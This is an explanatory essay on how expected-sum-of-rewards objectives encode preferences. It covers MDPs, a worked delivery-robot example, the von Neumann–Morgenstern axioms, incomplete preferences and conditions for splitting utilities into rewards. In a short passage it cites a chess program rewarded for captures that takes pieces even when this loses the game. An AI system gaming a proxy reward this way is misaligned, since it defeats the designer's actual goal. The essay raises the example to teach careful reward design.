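# Expected Sums of Rewards as Utility Functions: How the Standard AI Objective Encodes Preferences and What It Assumes

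## Sequential decision problems and the expected-reward objective

In a sequential decision problem, a decision-maker acts several times, and each action affects the situations in which it must act later. Examples include a firm restocking a warehouse every week, a program playing chess, and a robot crossing a city. Success is usually defined by assigning a number, the reward, to every step and looking for the way of acting that collects the highest total on average. This expected-reward objective is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error, and in much planning under uncertainty.

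An expected-reward objective also expresses preferences. Anyone who writes one has decided, knowingly or not, on trade-offs such as how many minutes of delay are as bad as a one-in-five chance of wrecking a machine.

The mathematics came out of operations research in the 1950s. Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a way of solving a long decision problem by working backwards from its end. In 1957 he introduced a version with random transitions, the Markov decision process (MDP), named after Andrey Markov, the Russian mathematician who developed the theory of chains of random events. Ronald Howard, whose practical problem was the mailing of the Sears catalogue, added a second solution method in 1960. In such business problems the reward at each step is typically money, so adding up the rewards is easy to justify. Reinforcement learning later adopted this formalism, largely in the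 form that Chris Watkins gave it in 1989, for tasks where someone has to choose the reward values because there are no financial records to take them from.

### A delivery robot and the vocabulary

A robot stands at a depot with a parcel. It can cross an icy shortcut, which takes one step and ends in a delivery with probability 0.8; otherwise the robot breaks and the parcel never arrives. Or it can take the road, which needs six steps and always ends in a delivery. The owner puts a delivery at 10 points, each step at a cost of 1 and a breakage at a cost of b, where b is still open. Written out step by step, the problem looks like this:

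| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| depot | take the ice | delivered | 0.8 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| depot | take the ice | broken | 0.2 | −1 − b |
| depot | take the road | road 1 | 1 | −1 |
| road 1 to road 4 | go on | next point on the road | 1 | −1 |
| road 5 | go on | delivered | 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

A state is a description of the situation at one time step, and it must contain everything that the next reward and transition depend on. The robot's problem has eight states: the depot, five points on the road, "delivered" and "broken". *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), treats this as a requirement on the description rather than on the world. A state has the Markov property if it includes every aspect of the past that affects the future. If each crossing weakened the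 ice, the state "depot" would also need to include a count of earlier crossings.

An action is one of the choices available to the agent in a state. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. For any s and a, these chances add up to 1. A transition is a single step, consisting of s, a and s′. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish, so it is the "outcome" of a sequential problem. The robot's problem has three possible trajectories: over the ice to a delivery, over the ice to a breakage, and along the road.

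A policy, written π, is a rule that specifies, for each situation, which action to take or the probability of taking each action. Always taking the ice is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at the depot.

The reward is the number attached to a single state or transition, and the return is the sum of the rewards along one trajectory. The three trajectories have returns of 9, −1 − b and 4.

### The objective

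The expected-reward objective is to choose the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ]

where

- t counts the time steps, starting from 0;
- r_t is the reward for the transition that begins at step t;
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step's reward is multiplied, so that the reward at step t counts γ^t times its face value;
- Σ adds these terms up over all the steps of a trajectory, which gives the return;
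- E takes the average of the return over all the trajectories that can occur, each weighted by its probability when the agent follows π;
- J(π) is the resulting single number, the score of the policy.

With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. With γ = 0.9 the reward at step 5 counts for about 0.59 of its face value. A discount factor below 1 keeps the sum finite when a process has no natural end and the rewards stay within bounds. For processes that do end, Sutton and Barto use a small device to keep one formula for both cases: they let the final state lead only to itself, for ever, with a reward of zero each time. (They also give the reward for the action at time t the index t + 1, because it arrives together with the next state. Both conventions are common.)

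The probability of a trajectory is a product. It multiplies the chance that the policy picks the first action by the chance that this action leads to the second state, and so on to the end. In the robot's problem the products are short. Without discounting, the policy of taking the ice scores

0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1 − b) = 7 − 0.2b

and the policy of taking the road scores 10 − 6 = 4. If a breakage costs 20, the road wins by 4 to 3. If it costs 10, the ice wins by 5 to 4. At b = 15 the two are equal. A coin toss at the depot scores halfway between the two routes, 3.5 when b = 20, so it never beats the better one.

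Crossing the ice saves five steps, which are worth 5 points. One crossing in five loses a delivery worth 10 points and adds a breakage penalty of b, for an expected loss of 0.2 × (10 + b). The break-even point is therefore b = 15. An owner who enters b = 10 has accepted that, on average, one trip in five will end with a broken robot in exchange for saving five steps per trip, perhaps without ever having considered the choice in those terms.

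Which route is better also depends on the 0.8, which is a fact about the ice and not a preference. If the ice held five times in six, the two routes would tie at 4 when b = 20. So an onlooker who sees the robot take the road cannot tell whether its owner especially dislikes breakages or distrusts the ice. The formula puts beliefs about the world in the transition probabilities and preferences in the rewards, and it is worth keeping them separate when writing a reward too.

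The value of a state under a given policy is the expected return from that state, and J(π) is the value of the starting state. The Bellman equation relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it, which makes it possible to find the best policy without listing every trajectory. Listing them is easy in a problem with three trajectories but impractical in backgammon, which has about 10^20 states by Sutton and Barto's count.

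### Where the reward attaches

Authors define the reward as a function of a state, r(s); a state and an action, r(s, a); or a full transition, r(s, a, s′). All three are Markov rewards, which depend only on the current transition. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) allows all three and excludes only rewards that depend on earlier history.

The full-transition form is the most detailed. Sutton and Barto use it for a robot that collects empty cans in an office. When the robot searches with a low battery, the same action in the same state earns −3 if the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot, and one point per can otherwise. The delivery robot's table has the same form, since the reward for taking the ice is 9 or −1 − b, depending on where the robot ends up.

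Averaging over the next state turns this into a reward on state-action pairs:

r(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) r(s, a, s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. Taking the ice then has the single reward 7 − 0.2b. Every policy keeps its score, so for the purpose of maximising J nothing has changed. Two things go missing all the same. With b = 20, both trajectories over the ice now have a return of 3, where before the delivery had 9 and the breakage −21, so the returns of single trajectories no longer reflect how good those trajectories are. And the probability 0.8 is now inside the reward. If the ice turns out to be more slippery than the owner thought, she has to recompute a number that was meant to express only her preferences. A designer who is still working out what she wants does better to write rewards on full transitions and leave the averaging to the algorithm.

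In this problem, rewards could also be assigned to states alone: −1 for reaching any point on the road, 9 for "delivered", and −1 − b for "broken". This works because every way of reaching a given state carries the same penalty. If the robot could also sprint along the last stretch of road, with a penalty of 2 instead of 1, reaching "delivered" would need a reward of 8 after a sprint and 9 otherwise, which a reward that depends only on the state cannot provide.

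Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of "7" has meaning only through the preferences that the whole set of rewards represents. The robot example supports this. Doubling all the numbers, to 20 for a delivery, 2 for a step and 2b for a breakage, changes none of the robot's choices. Adding a constant to the reward for each step, however, can change them. One extra point per step cancels the step penalty, which raises the road's expected total from 4 to 10 but the ice's only from 7 − 0.2b to 8 − 0.2b. With b = 10, the robot now takes the road instead of the ice. The change favours whichever route has more steps, so a designer who adds a small bonus per step "to keep the rewards positive" can reverse a decision without noticing.

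### The designer and the agent

The designer in this example is the person or organisation whose preferences the reward is meant to express, and the agent is the system that chooses actions to maximise the reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues call them Alice and Bob. Alice must answer two separate questions, what the task is and which signal will convey it to Bob, and in their view reward addresses only the second. Alice may think of her task as a set of acceptable behaviours, as a ranking of trajectories, or in some other form, and the reward is her translation of it.

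Translating a goal into rewards can fail even in very simple cases. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes an exercise in which a designer gives a robot +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, without discounting, and then finds that the robot shows no improvement. Every policy that eventually escapes has a return of 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so escaping faster does not increase the return. The more usual choice, a reward of −1 for every step before the exit, would have expressed the designer's preference for a quick escape. Sutton and Barto also warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them even when doing so loses the game. They advise using the reward to specify what the designer wants achieved and putting any knowledge of how to achieve it elsewhere, for instance in the agent's initial policy.

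The designer and the agent may also observe different things. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) separately treats the case in which the preferences belong to a designer with her own observations, which can contain more than the agent's. For example, the delivery robot's owner may hear from a customer that the parcel arrived crushed, while the robot has no sensor for the parcel's condition. Her preferences then concern trajectories as she sees them, and the robot's states do not distinguish a crushed parcel from an intact one.

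A further convention places the reward outside the agent. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. They include the computation of the reward, even when it happens inside the robot's own body, because an agent that could set its rewards at will would have no task left. The model assumes this separation, but whether it holds in a real machine depends on how the machine is built.

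### The reward hypothesis

Nothing so far shows that every goal can be expressed in terms of rewards. The claim that every goal can be is called the reward hypothesis, which Sutton put forward in 2004. As Bowling and colleagues quote it, the hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...". A scalar is a single number.

The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues point out that if he and Sutton are both right, solving reinforcement learning is sufficient for building artificial intelligence. As evidence for the hypothesis, Sutton and Barto's textbook lists tasks, from walking to checkers, for which researchers have found or could easily find suitable rewards. The list is good evidence that the method is widely useful, but it cannot establish a statement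 about all goals. The phrase "well thought of" is also too loose for the hypothesis to be proved or refuted as it stands. Bowling and colleagues make the hypothesis exact and list the conditions on preferences, or axioms, under which it holds. Abel, Dabney and colleagues had already found tasks that no Markov reward on the given states can express. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes the hypothesis among three implicit assumptions from which the field should subtly depart. Little has changed in practice, and Abel and Ho, writing in 2026, still describe the MDP with an expected discounted sum of rewards as the standard formulation.

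A stronger claim with a similar name comes from *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Its examples include a squirrel, which needs perception, memory and planning just to keep its hunger down, and AlphaZero, a game-playing program that received a reward only at the end of each game yet developed new openings and a sense of the whole board. Critics disputed the proposal, including in a published response titled *Scalar reward is not enough*.

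Silver and colleagues warn against confusing their hypothesis, which concerns the abilities that emerge in the pursuit of any one reward, with Sutton's, which concerns the goals a reward can represent. They expect many different rewards to produce much the same abilities in a rich enough environment. If so, an agent's competence is no evidence that the designer chose the right reward.

### The order of work

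Anyone writing or evaluating a reward can work through the questions in an order where each answer helps with the next. The robot's owner first needs a consistent ranking of the three trajectories and of gambles over them, such as the ice, before numbers can represent it. A utility assigns a number to each whole trajectory so that ranking the gambles by their average utility matches her ranking. She then has to test whether that utility can be split into rewards for single steps, and decide how many steps count and whether later ones count for less.

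Once these choices are fixed, averaging over the random transitions and finding the best policy is a matter of computation. The objective itself may still be unsuitable. It may be impossible to express the task with any reward on the given states, in which case the states or the form of the objective have to change. The owner may also care how widely the returns vary, as the owner of a single irreplaceable robot well might, and then the average is the wrong measure for her. The objective for training a language model raises the same questions on a much larger scale. The last step, for a robot or a language model, is to compare the behaviour the finished reward favours with the behaviour the designer wants.

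## Ranking outcomes and gambles over outcomes

The delivery robot's owner began with numbers, but someone who has none yet must start with her preferences among possible outcomes, which the numbers are meant to express. Decision theory explains precisely when numbers can represent such preferences and how to find them.

The owner compares whole trajectories. Two of the robot's three trajectories end in the same state, "delivered", yet she prefers the one that takes one step to the one that takes six. A ranking of final states could not capture this preference. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) illustrates the difference with sports. In tennis and freestyle swimming only the final result matters, while in diving and figure skating the judges score the whole performance.

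Ranking the three trajectories is not enough to decide which way the robot should go. Quick delivery ranks first, slow delivery second and breakage last, whether the penalty for a breakage is 10 or 20. But the ice is the better route if the penalty is 10, and the road is better if it is 20. When a choice involves chance, it also matters how much worse a breakage is than a slow delivery, and the ranking leaves this out.

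The owner therefore has to rank gambles as well. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Sending the robot over the ice is the lottery

0.8 quick + 0.2 broken

where the plus sign only lists the possibilities. The road is a lottery with a single outcome. A lottery can also have other lotteries as its prizes. Tossing a coin at the depot gives the road or the ice with equal chances, which comes to 0.5 slow + 0.4 quick + 0.1 broken. Treating the two descriptions as the same assumes that the owner does not care in how many stages chance does its work.

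Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of all such lotteries, including those that no policy could bring about in the given environment. This is a lot to ask, but it is useful in practice. If an owner has already ranked crossing the ice at every probability that it will hold, she doesn't have to reconsider her preferences when the weather changes that probability.

### Four conditions on the ranking

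In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated the axioms under which a ranking of lotteries corresponds to a set of numbers. Below, L, M and N stand for any lotteries.

Completeness requires that, for any two gambles L and M, L is at least as good as M, M is at least as good as L, or both. If both hold, the person is indifferent. Bowling and colleagues give the example of someone who would be equally satisfied with an apple or a banana. That person has compared the two and found them equal, which is different from having no view.

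Transitivity requires that if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N. A sensible-looking rule of thumb can violate this. Suppose the owner judges two deliveries by the condition of the parcel when they are within three steps of each other, and by speed otherwise. She then prefers a four-step delivery with a dent to a one-step delivery with a crushed corner, and an undamaged seven-step delivery to the four-step one. But she also prefers the one-step delivery to the seven-step one. No assignment of numbers to the three deliveries can match these preferences. If she would pay a little for each exchange, a dealer could trade her around the cycle repeatedly and collect a fee every time. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

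Under the independence axiom, L is at least as good as M exactly when, for any probability p below 1, the mixture (1 − p)L + pN is at least as good as (1 − p)M + pN. Suppose one coin pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and a second coin with the same odds pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, the argument goes, because the choice of coin makes no difference on tails and is a choice between an apple and a banana on heads.

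Continuity requires that if L is at least as good as M and M is at least as good as N, some probability p makes pL + (1 − p)N exactly as good as M. An owner who holds that no gain in speed justifies any risk of injuring a pedestrian, however small, violates this condition. Suppose a gamble gives a quick delivery with probability p and an injury otherwise. She considers it worse than a slow delivery at every p below 1 and better at p = 1, so no p makes the two equally good. She may not really hold that view, since the road has pedestrians too and she still sends the robot out. Representing the preferences of someone who does hold it takes more than one number per outcome. Bowling and colleagues cite Melvin Hausner, who dropped continuity in 1953 and obtained utilities with several dimensions.

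### The theorem and the scale

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking of lotteries meets these four conditions if and only if there is a function u, the utility, with two properties:

- L is at least as good as M exactly when u(L) ≥ u(M);
- the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, u(L) = Σ p(x) u(x), where p(x) is the chance of outcome x.

The proof starts constructing the utility function u by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. By continuity, every outcome x between them has a break-even chance u(x), at which x for certain is as good as a gamble that yields the best outcome with that chance and the worst otherwise. Independence allows each outcome in a lottery to be swapped for its break-even gamble without making the lottery better or worse. After the swaps, only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the chance of the best is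 Σ p(x) u(x). The owner prefers whichever of two lotteries makes this chance higher.

For the robot, the best outcome is a quick delivery and the worst is a breakage. With b = 20 the returns are 9 for a quick delivery, 4 for a slow one and −21 for a breakage, so the break-even chance for a slow delivery solves

9p − 21(1 − p) = 4

which gives p = 25/30, or about 0.833. On the new scale a slow delivery is worth 0.833. The ice offers a quick delivery with a chance of only 0.8, so the road wins.

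Multiplying these utilities by 30 and subtracting 21 gives back 9, 4 and −21. The utility is unique "up to positive affine transformation", meaning that if u represents the preferences, so does αu + β for any positive α and any β, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. The position of zero and the ratio of two utilities therefore have no meaning, but ratios of differences do. On every scale, the step from quick to slow delivery is a fifth as large as the step from slow delivery to breakage (5 points against 25). Adding a point per step is not a change of scale, because β must be the same for every trajectory and longer trajectories would gain more points.

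Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage and others later proved similar theorems in which the probabilities are the decision-maker's own degrees of belief. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* presents these theorems as the most compelling argument for maximising expected utility, because they derive the rule from modest-looking conditions on preferences. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh state the original theorem for any countable set of outcomes. This covers all finite trajectories if the states and actions are countable, but infinite trajectories need a further axiom.

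Most designers of rewards write the numbers first. Because the theorem is an "if and only if" statement, the resulting expected-reward objective always satisfies all four conditions, even though the designer's preferences may not. If they don't, the objective imposes a preference ordering that she does not hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* asks designers to consider, each time, whether that is appropriate.

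### Asking for the break-even chance

The construction is also a way to interview a designer. The owner may have no idea what number to give a breakage, but she can answer a question about a choice: "How likely would the ice have to be to hold before you would be just as happy with it as with the road?" If a delivery is worth 10 and a step costs 1, an answer of p implies

b = (10p − 5) / (1 − p)

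| Break-even chance p | Implied cost of a breakage b |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 15 |
| 0.833 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 490 |

The implied penalty for a breakage rises steeply towards the bottom of the table. Few people can tell by introspection whether their break-even chance is 0.95 or 0.99, but the penalty at 0.99 is more than five times the penalty at 0.95. This imprecision may not matter for a single decision. If the ice holds four times in five, the owner only has to know whether her break-even chance is above or below 0.8. The imprecision matters when she wants to use the same reward on many kinds of ice, and most of all when the bad outcome is rare and severe.

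Adding another outcome makes it possible to check the owner's answers against each other during the interview, before any inconsistency shows up in the robot's behaviour. Suppose a delivery that needs ten steps has a return of 0. Its break-even chance should be 0.7 against a gamble between a quick delivery and a breakage, and 0.84 against a gamble between a slow delivery and a breakage, because 0.84 × 0.833 = 0.7. An owner who has answered 0.833 for the slow delivery and 0.7 for the ten-step one has therefore committed herself to 0.84. If she answers 0.95 instead, no set of numbers will fit all three answers, and either she has made a mistake or her preferences violate one of the conditions.

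This method needs one answer for every trajectory except the best and the worst. A problem with ten successive two-way choices has 1,024 trajectories, so it needs 1,022 answers. Assigning rewards to single steps would require far fewer answers, but preferences would have to meet another condition besides these four.

### Options that resist comparison

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted completeness, the assumption that a person can always decide between two alternatives, and it is still the most disputed of their conditions.

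Suppose the robot can also cut through a courtyard, which takes three steps, but its cameras then film people in their homes. After thinking about it, the owner prefers neither the courtyard nor the road. We can test whether she is indifferent by shortening the courtyard route to two steps. If she had considered the routes equally good, she would now have to prefer the courtyard. If she still has no preference, she was not indifferent, and completeness fails. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes this small-improvement test and applies it to a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. A slightly larger contribution to the war would not have settled the choice for him.

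Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, explains "incommensurable" as lacking a common measure, and complains that the word covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas". In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she argued that two careers, such as accounting and skydiving, may be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good, and she called them "on a par". Other philosophers hold that the chooser simply does not know which option is better. Wang rejects that view, arguing that the student's choice would have stayed hard even if he had known exactly what would follow from each option. For a designer of rewards, it makes little difference whether the options are on a par or incomparable, because a reward makes the courtyard better than the road, worse, or exactly equal, and if they are equal, a difference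 of one step is enough to make one of them better.

Comparing options in a specific respect removes some of the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of two careers that are incommensurable in the sense of purpose they bring, though one is clearly better for financial stability. Similarly, the owner can easily say which route is more punctual. But the reward determines everything the robot does, including whom it films, so comparing punctuality alone leaves open the harder question of which route is better overall.

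The robot will go one way or the other regardless, but this does not make its designer's preferences complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, completeness holds automatically if a preference is only a disposition to choose and a choice has to be made. Completeness is open to doubt if a preference is a judgement that one option is better, which is how most philosophers understand it. A reward is meant to express the designer's judgement, but the robot's choice fills the gap in her preferences without her having decided anything. Wang finds the same thing in self-driving cars, whose planners add up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers tune the weights on test scenarios, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk among road users.

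Decision theory can do without completeness. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without that axiom. In 1964 he corrected one of its theorems, which was false as stated and needed stronger assumptions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions. One lottery is at least as good as another only if every function in the set ranks it at least as high.

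The robot's owner might put the figure for a breakage between 12 and 20 but be unwilling to commit to a number in that range. At b = 12, the ice and the road are equally good if the ice holds with probability 0.773, and at b = 20 they are equally good if it holds with probability 0.833. If the probability is above 0.833, she prefers the ice at every figure in her range, and if it is below 0.773, she prefers the road at every figure. Between those probabilities she has no preference, and the actual ice, at 0.8, falls there. In such cases the robot could ask her or follow a default that she has chosen knowingly. Either is more faithful to her than picking b = 16 because it is in the middle.

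The usual argument against gaps like this is another money pump. Suppose the owner has the two-step courtyard route. She has no preference between that and the road, so she accepts the road in exchange. She also has no preference between the road and the three-step courtyard route, so she accepts that trade too, and ends up with something worse than what she started with. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that she is safe as long as she never accepts an option worse than one she has already turned down. The reply works, and they conclude that rationality does not require completeness. In a sequential problem, however, a robot that follows this rule has to remember past offers, because the rule depends on them.

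### Choices that break independence

Now suppose a storm is forecast. With probability 0.75 it will wreck the robot on either route, and with probability 0.25 it will stay away. The options become:

- road: 0.25 slow + 0.75 broken
- ice: 0.2 quick + 0.8 broken

An owner who chose the road in good weather may well switch to the ice under the forecast. She thinks that delivery is now unlikely either way and that 0.2 is hardly less than 0.25, so the robot might as well take the quicker route. No utility function allows both choices. Preferring the road in good weather means u(slow) > 0.8 u(quick) + 0.2 u(broken). Preferring the ice under the forecast means 0.25 u(slow) + 0.75 u(broken) < 0.2 u(quick) + 0.8 u(broken), which simplifies to the first inequality with its sign reversed. With b = 20, the road still has the higher expected value under the forecast, at −14.75 compared with −15 for the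 ice.

The French economist Maurice Allais published choices of this kind, with large sums of money as prizes, in 1953. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* cites his paradox as evidence that independence excludes goals that people have. (It calls the condition "independence of irrelevant alternatives", a name that usually belongs to a different one.)

The case for independence is that the route matters only if the storm stays away, and the owner then faces the good-weather choice, in which she wanted the road. If she had sent the robot towards the ice before the sky cleared, she would call it back afterwards. A ranking that violates independence thus leads her to make plans she would later reverse. The best reply on her behalf is that losing a robot on the ice when a safe road was open is a blunder, while losing it in a storm is bad luck. If she stands by that distinction, she can give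 the two breakages different utilities and still satisfy independence, but her outcomes must then include what else the robot could have done. Hard constraints and a dislike of variable returns can also violate independence, and they call into question the use of the average.

Allais's choices are part of a large body of evidence that people do not maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* covers the best-known failures of expected utility theory and some of the proposed alternatives. Bowling and colleagues answer that expressing a goal is distinct from the behaviour that results from pursuing it. Their theorem is about goals and assumes that people can state them rationally.

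This seems right as a reply to the experiments. A designer who makes the storm choices, sees that they conflict and revises one of them has lost nothing by accepting independence, and the interview has helped her. But someone who has thought about the courtyard and still finds neither route better is not making a mistake that a clearer statement of her goal would fix. Her goal, as far as she has one, is incomplete, so in her case the presumption itself is in dispute.

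### Preferences as the starting point

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also make a more general objection, which applies even to someone who satisfies all four conditions. They call approaches to AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values) "preferentist" if they treat preferences as basic. In their view, people construct preferences out of reasons and values, and an ordering leaves out the reasons. The robot's owner may prefer the road because she hates waste or because customers complain about crushed parcels, but her ranking of the three trajectories is the same in both cases. If she buys a robot with a padded hold, the ranking alone does not show whether she should change it.

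The four axioms do not test whether a preference is acceptable. An owner who wanted as many broken robots as possible could satisfy them all. Even a system that does nothing maximises some utility function, so we learn little about a system's aims from knowing that a utility function can represent them. Preferences also change through learning, habit and sometimes pressure, so it is unclear whether a long-lived assistant should satisfy the preferences its user has today or those the same user will have in ten years.

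Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align each system with standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. This deals better with unacceptable preferences than a utility function does, but it helps less with hard choices. A standard that calls for an assistant to be both honest and kind leaves open what it should do when it must choose between them. They also concede that utility functions have the advantage of being compact. A long list of separate comparisons would take up enormous space and give little guidance in a new situation.

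The objection seems to apply to actual research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. This finding does not show how often the substitution does harm.

The harm from assuming a complete ranking depends largely on how broad the task is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single scalar reward for narrow contexts, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration off against another and end up with a complete ranking. They reject it for a general-purpose assistant active across a person's whole life. A robot that carries parcels between a depot and a customer has a narrow task, at least as long as its map leaves out the courtyard.

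## Testing whether a utility splits into a sum of rewards

Any utility for whole trajectories turns into a sum of rewards if each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Write t for a transition (no longer for a time step), h for the history before it, and h·t for h followed by t. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for t as the change it makes to the utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

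Adding up these changes along a trajectory cancels every intermediate term. The sum equals the utility of the whole trajectory if the empty trajectory, in which nothing has happened yet, has a utility of 0.

This works for anyone who satisfies the four basic axioms, but computing each reward requires knowing every previous step. At step 500 that means 499 steps, which may be more than the agent or an outside observer can store. It also doesn't reduce the owner's work, because she still needs a number for every different past. Rewards on single transitions would reduce the earlier problem of ten successive two-way choices to 20 numbers, if the state records only how many choices the robot has made. But they work only if her preferences have a particular structure.

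The delivery robot's three trajectories are no help in finding out whether they do. They have no transition in common, so rewards on transitions can match any utilities at all. A misfit can appear only where the same transition belongs to several trajectories, because its one reward then has to be right in all of them. So suppose the robot makes a longer trip past a halfway point and can drive each half fast or slowly. The owner gives the four possible trips these utilities, with one still open:

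| | Fast second half | Slow second half |
|---|---|---|
| Fast first half | 10 | 7 |
| Slow first half | 6 | x |

If x = 3, the utility splits into a sum of rewards. The first half of the trip earns 7 points if it is fast and 3 if it is slow, and the second half earns 3 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow. Driving the second half fast then adds 3 points whether the first half was fast or slow. No other value of x allows a plain sum, though a slightly richer formula works for some values.

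### Preferences that ignore the past

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh arrange the possible structures as a ladder of increasingly strict conditions. Their outcomes are finite trajectories of any length, including fragments that begin or end partway through a task. The weakest condition is memorylessness. Take any trajectory τ that ends in a state s, and any two lotteries L and M over what happens from s onwards. Memorylessness requires that

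τ·L is at least as good as τ·M exactly when L is at least as good as M.

Under this condition, the past can make all possible futures better or worse but cannot change how they rank against each other. In the table, the owner meets the condition if x is below 6, because she then prefers a fast second half after either start. At x = 7 she violates it, perhaps because a customer who hears of a delay goes out for an hour, which makes an early arrival after a slow start a nuisance.

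Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh motivate the condition by analogy with the Markov property. If the present state contains all the information needed to predict the future, they find it reasonable to assume that it also contains all the information needed to compare futures. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a state can leave out anything that has no effect on later transitions, and the owner may care about some of those things. For example, a customer's absence affects when she wants the robot to arrive, even though it has no effect on the road ahead. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) studies the case where the physical state is Markov but preferences depend on the entire history.

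When memorylessness holds together with the four basic axioms, the utility takes the form

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) u(τ)

where τ is now whatever follows t, r(t) is a reward, and m(t) is a positive multiplier on everything after t. The converse also holds. Each transition therefore needs two numbers.

To see why the relationship has to be a straight line, take three ways of continuing from some state, worth 10, 4 and 0 on their own. The middle one is exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.4 chance of the best and a 0.6 chance of the worst. Now put the same transition t in front of all three. Since t cannot change how futures rank, the break-even chance is still 0.4. If t followed by the best continuation is worth 7 and t followed by the worst is worth 2, then t followed by the middle one must be worth

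0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 2 = 4

All three values fit the line 2 + 0.5u, so r(t) = 2 and m(t) = 0.5. Any other continuation has its own break-even chance and falls on the same line. The slope is positive because t is not allowed to reverse the ranking. More generally, u(L) and u(t·L) are two utilities for the same preferences over L, and two such utilities can differ only in their zero and unit.

With x = 5, a fast second half adds 3 points after a fast start and 1 point after a slow one. We can reproduce the table with first-half rewards of 7 for fast and 5 for slow, and second-half rewards of 3 for fast and 0 for slow, if we multiply the second-half reward by 1 after a fast start and by 1/3 after a slow one. One interpretation is that a customer who has already waited minds a further wait less.

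Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call a decision process with such returns an affine-reward MDP. As long as the values of all policies exist, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, as in an ordinary MDP. By the time the robot reaches the halfway point, it has accumulated a positive multiplier, and multiplying all the remaining options by the same positive number doesn't change which is best. They left efficient learning algorithms for such processes to future work. Bowling and colleagues describe a way to use these returns without changing the agent. The designer multiplies each reward by the accumulated multipliers before sending it, and the agent just adds up what it receives. The designer then has to store a running product, which is still far less than the whole history.

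Memorylessness alone permits some odd preferences, such as ranking a trip that is better in both halves below one that is worse in both. Suppose the better first half has a reward of 1 and multiplies the value of the second half by 0.1, while the worse first half has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. If the better second half is worth 3 and the worse one is worth 2, the trip with both better halves is worth 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3, and the trip with both worse halves is worth 0 + 1 × 2 = 2.

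### When a plain sum is enough

An ordinary sum of rewards requires all the multipliers to be 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh obtain this from a condition they call additivity. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be two pasts that end in the same state, L and M two lotteries over what happens from there, and N and K any other lotteries. Additivity requires, for every probability p, that

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N is at least as good as p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

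exactly when the same comparison holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁.

If N and K were the same, this would only test whether the owner prefers L to M after both pasts, which is memorylessness again. When they differ, she has to weigh the gain from L over M against the difference between N and K. Her answer then depends on the size of that gain, which additivity requires to be the same after every past.

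The proof that m(t) = 1 is short. An even-odds gamble between a continuation τ and stopping at once is as good as itself:

½τ + ½(stop) is exactly as good as ½(stop) + ½τ

Additivity allows t to go in front of the first item on each side, which gives

½(t·τ) + ½(stop) is exactly as good as ½t + ½τ

In terms of utility, r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ), so m(t) = 1 whenever u(τ) is not zero. If every possible continuation has zero utility, m(t) has no effect and we can set it to 1.

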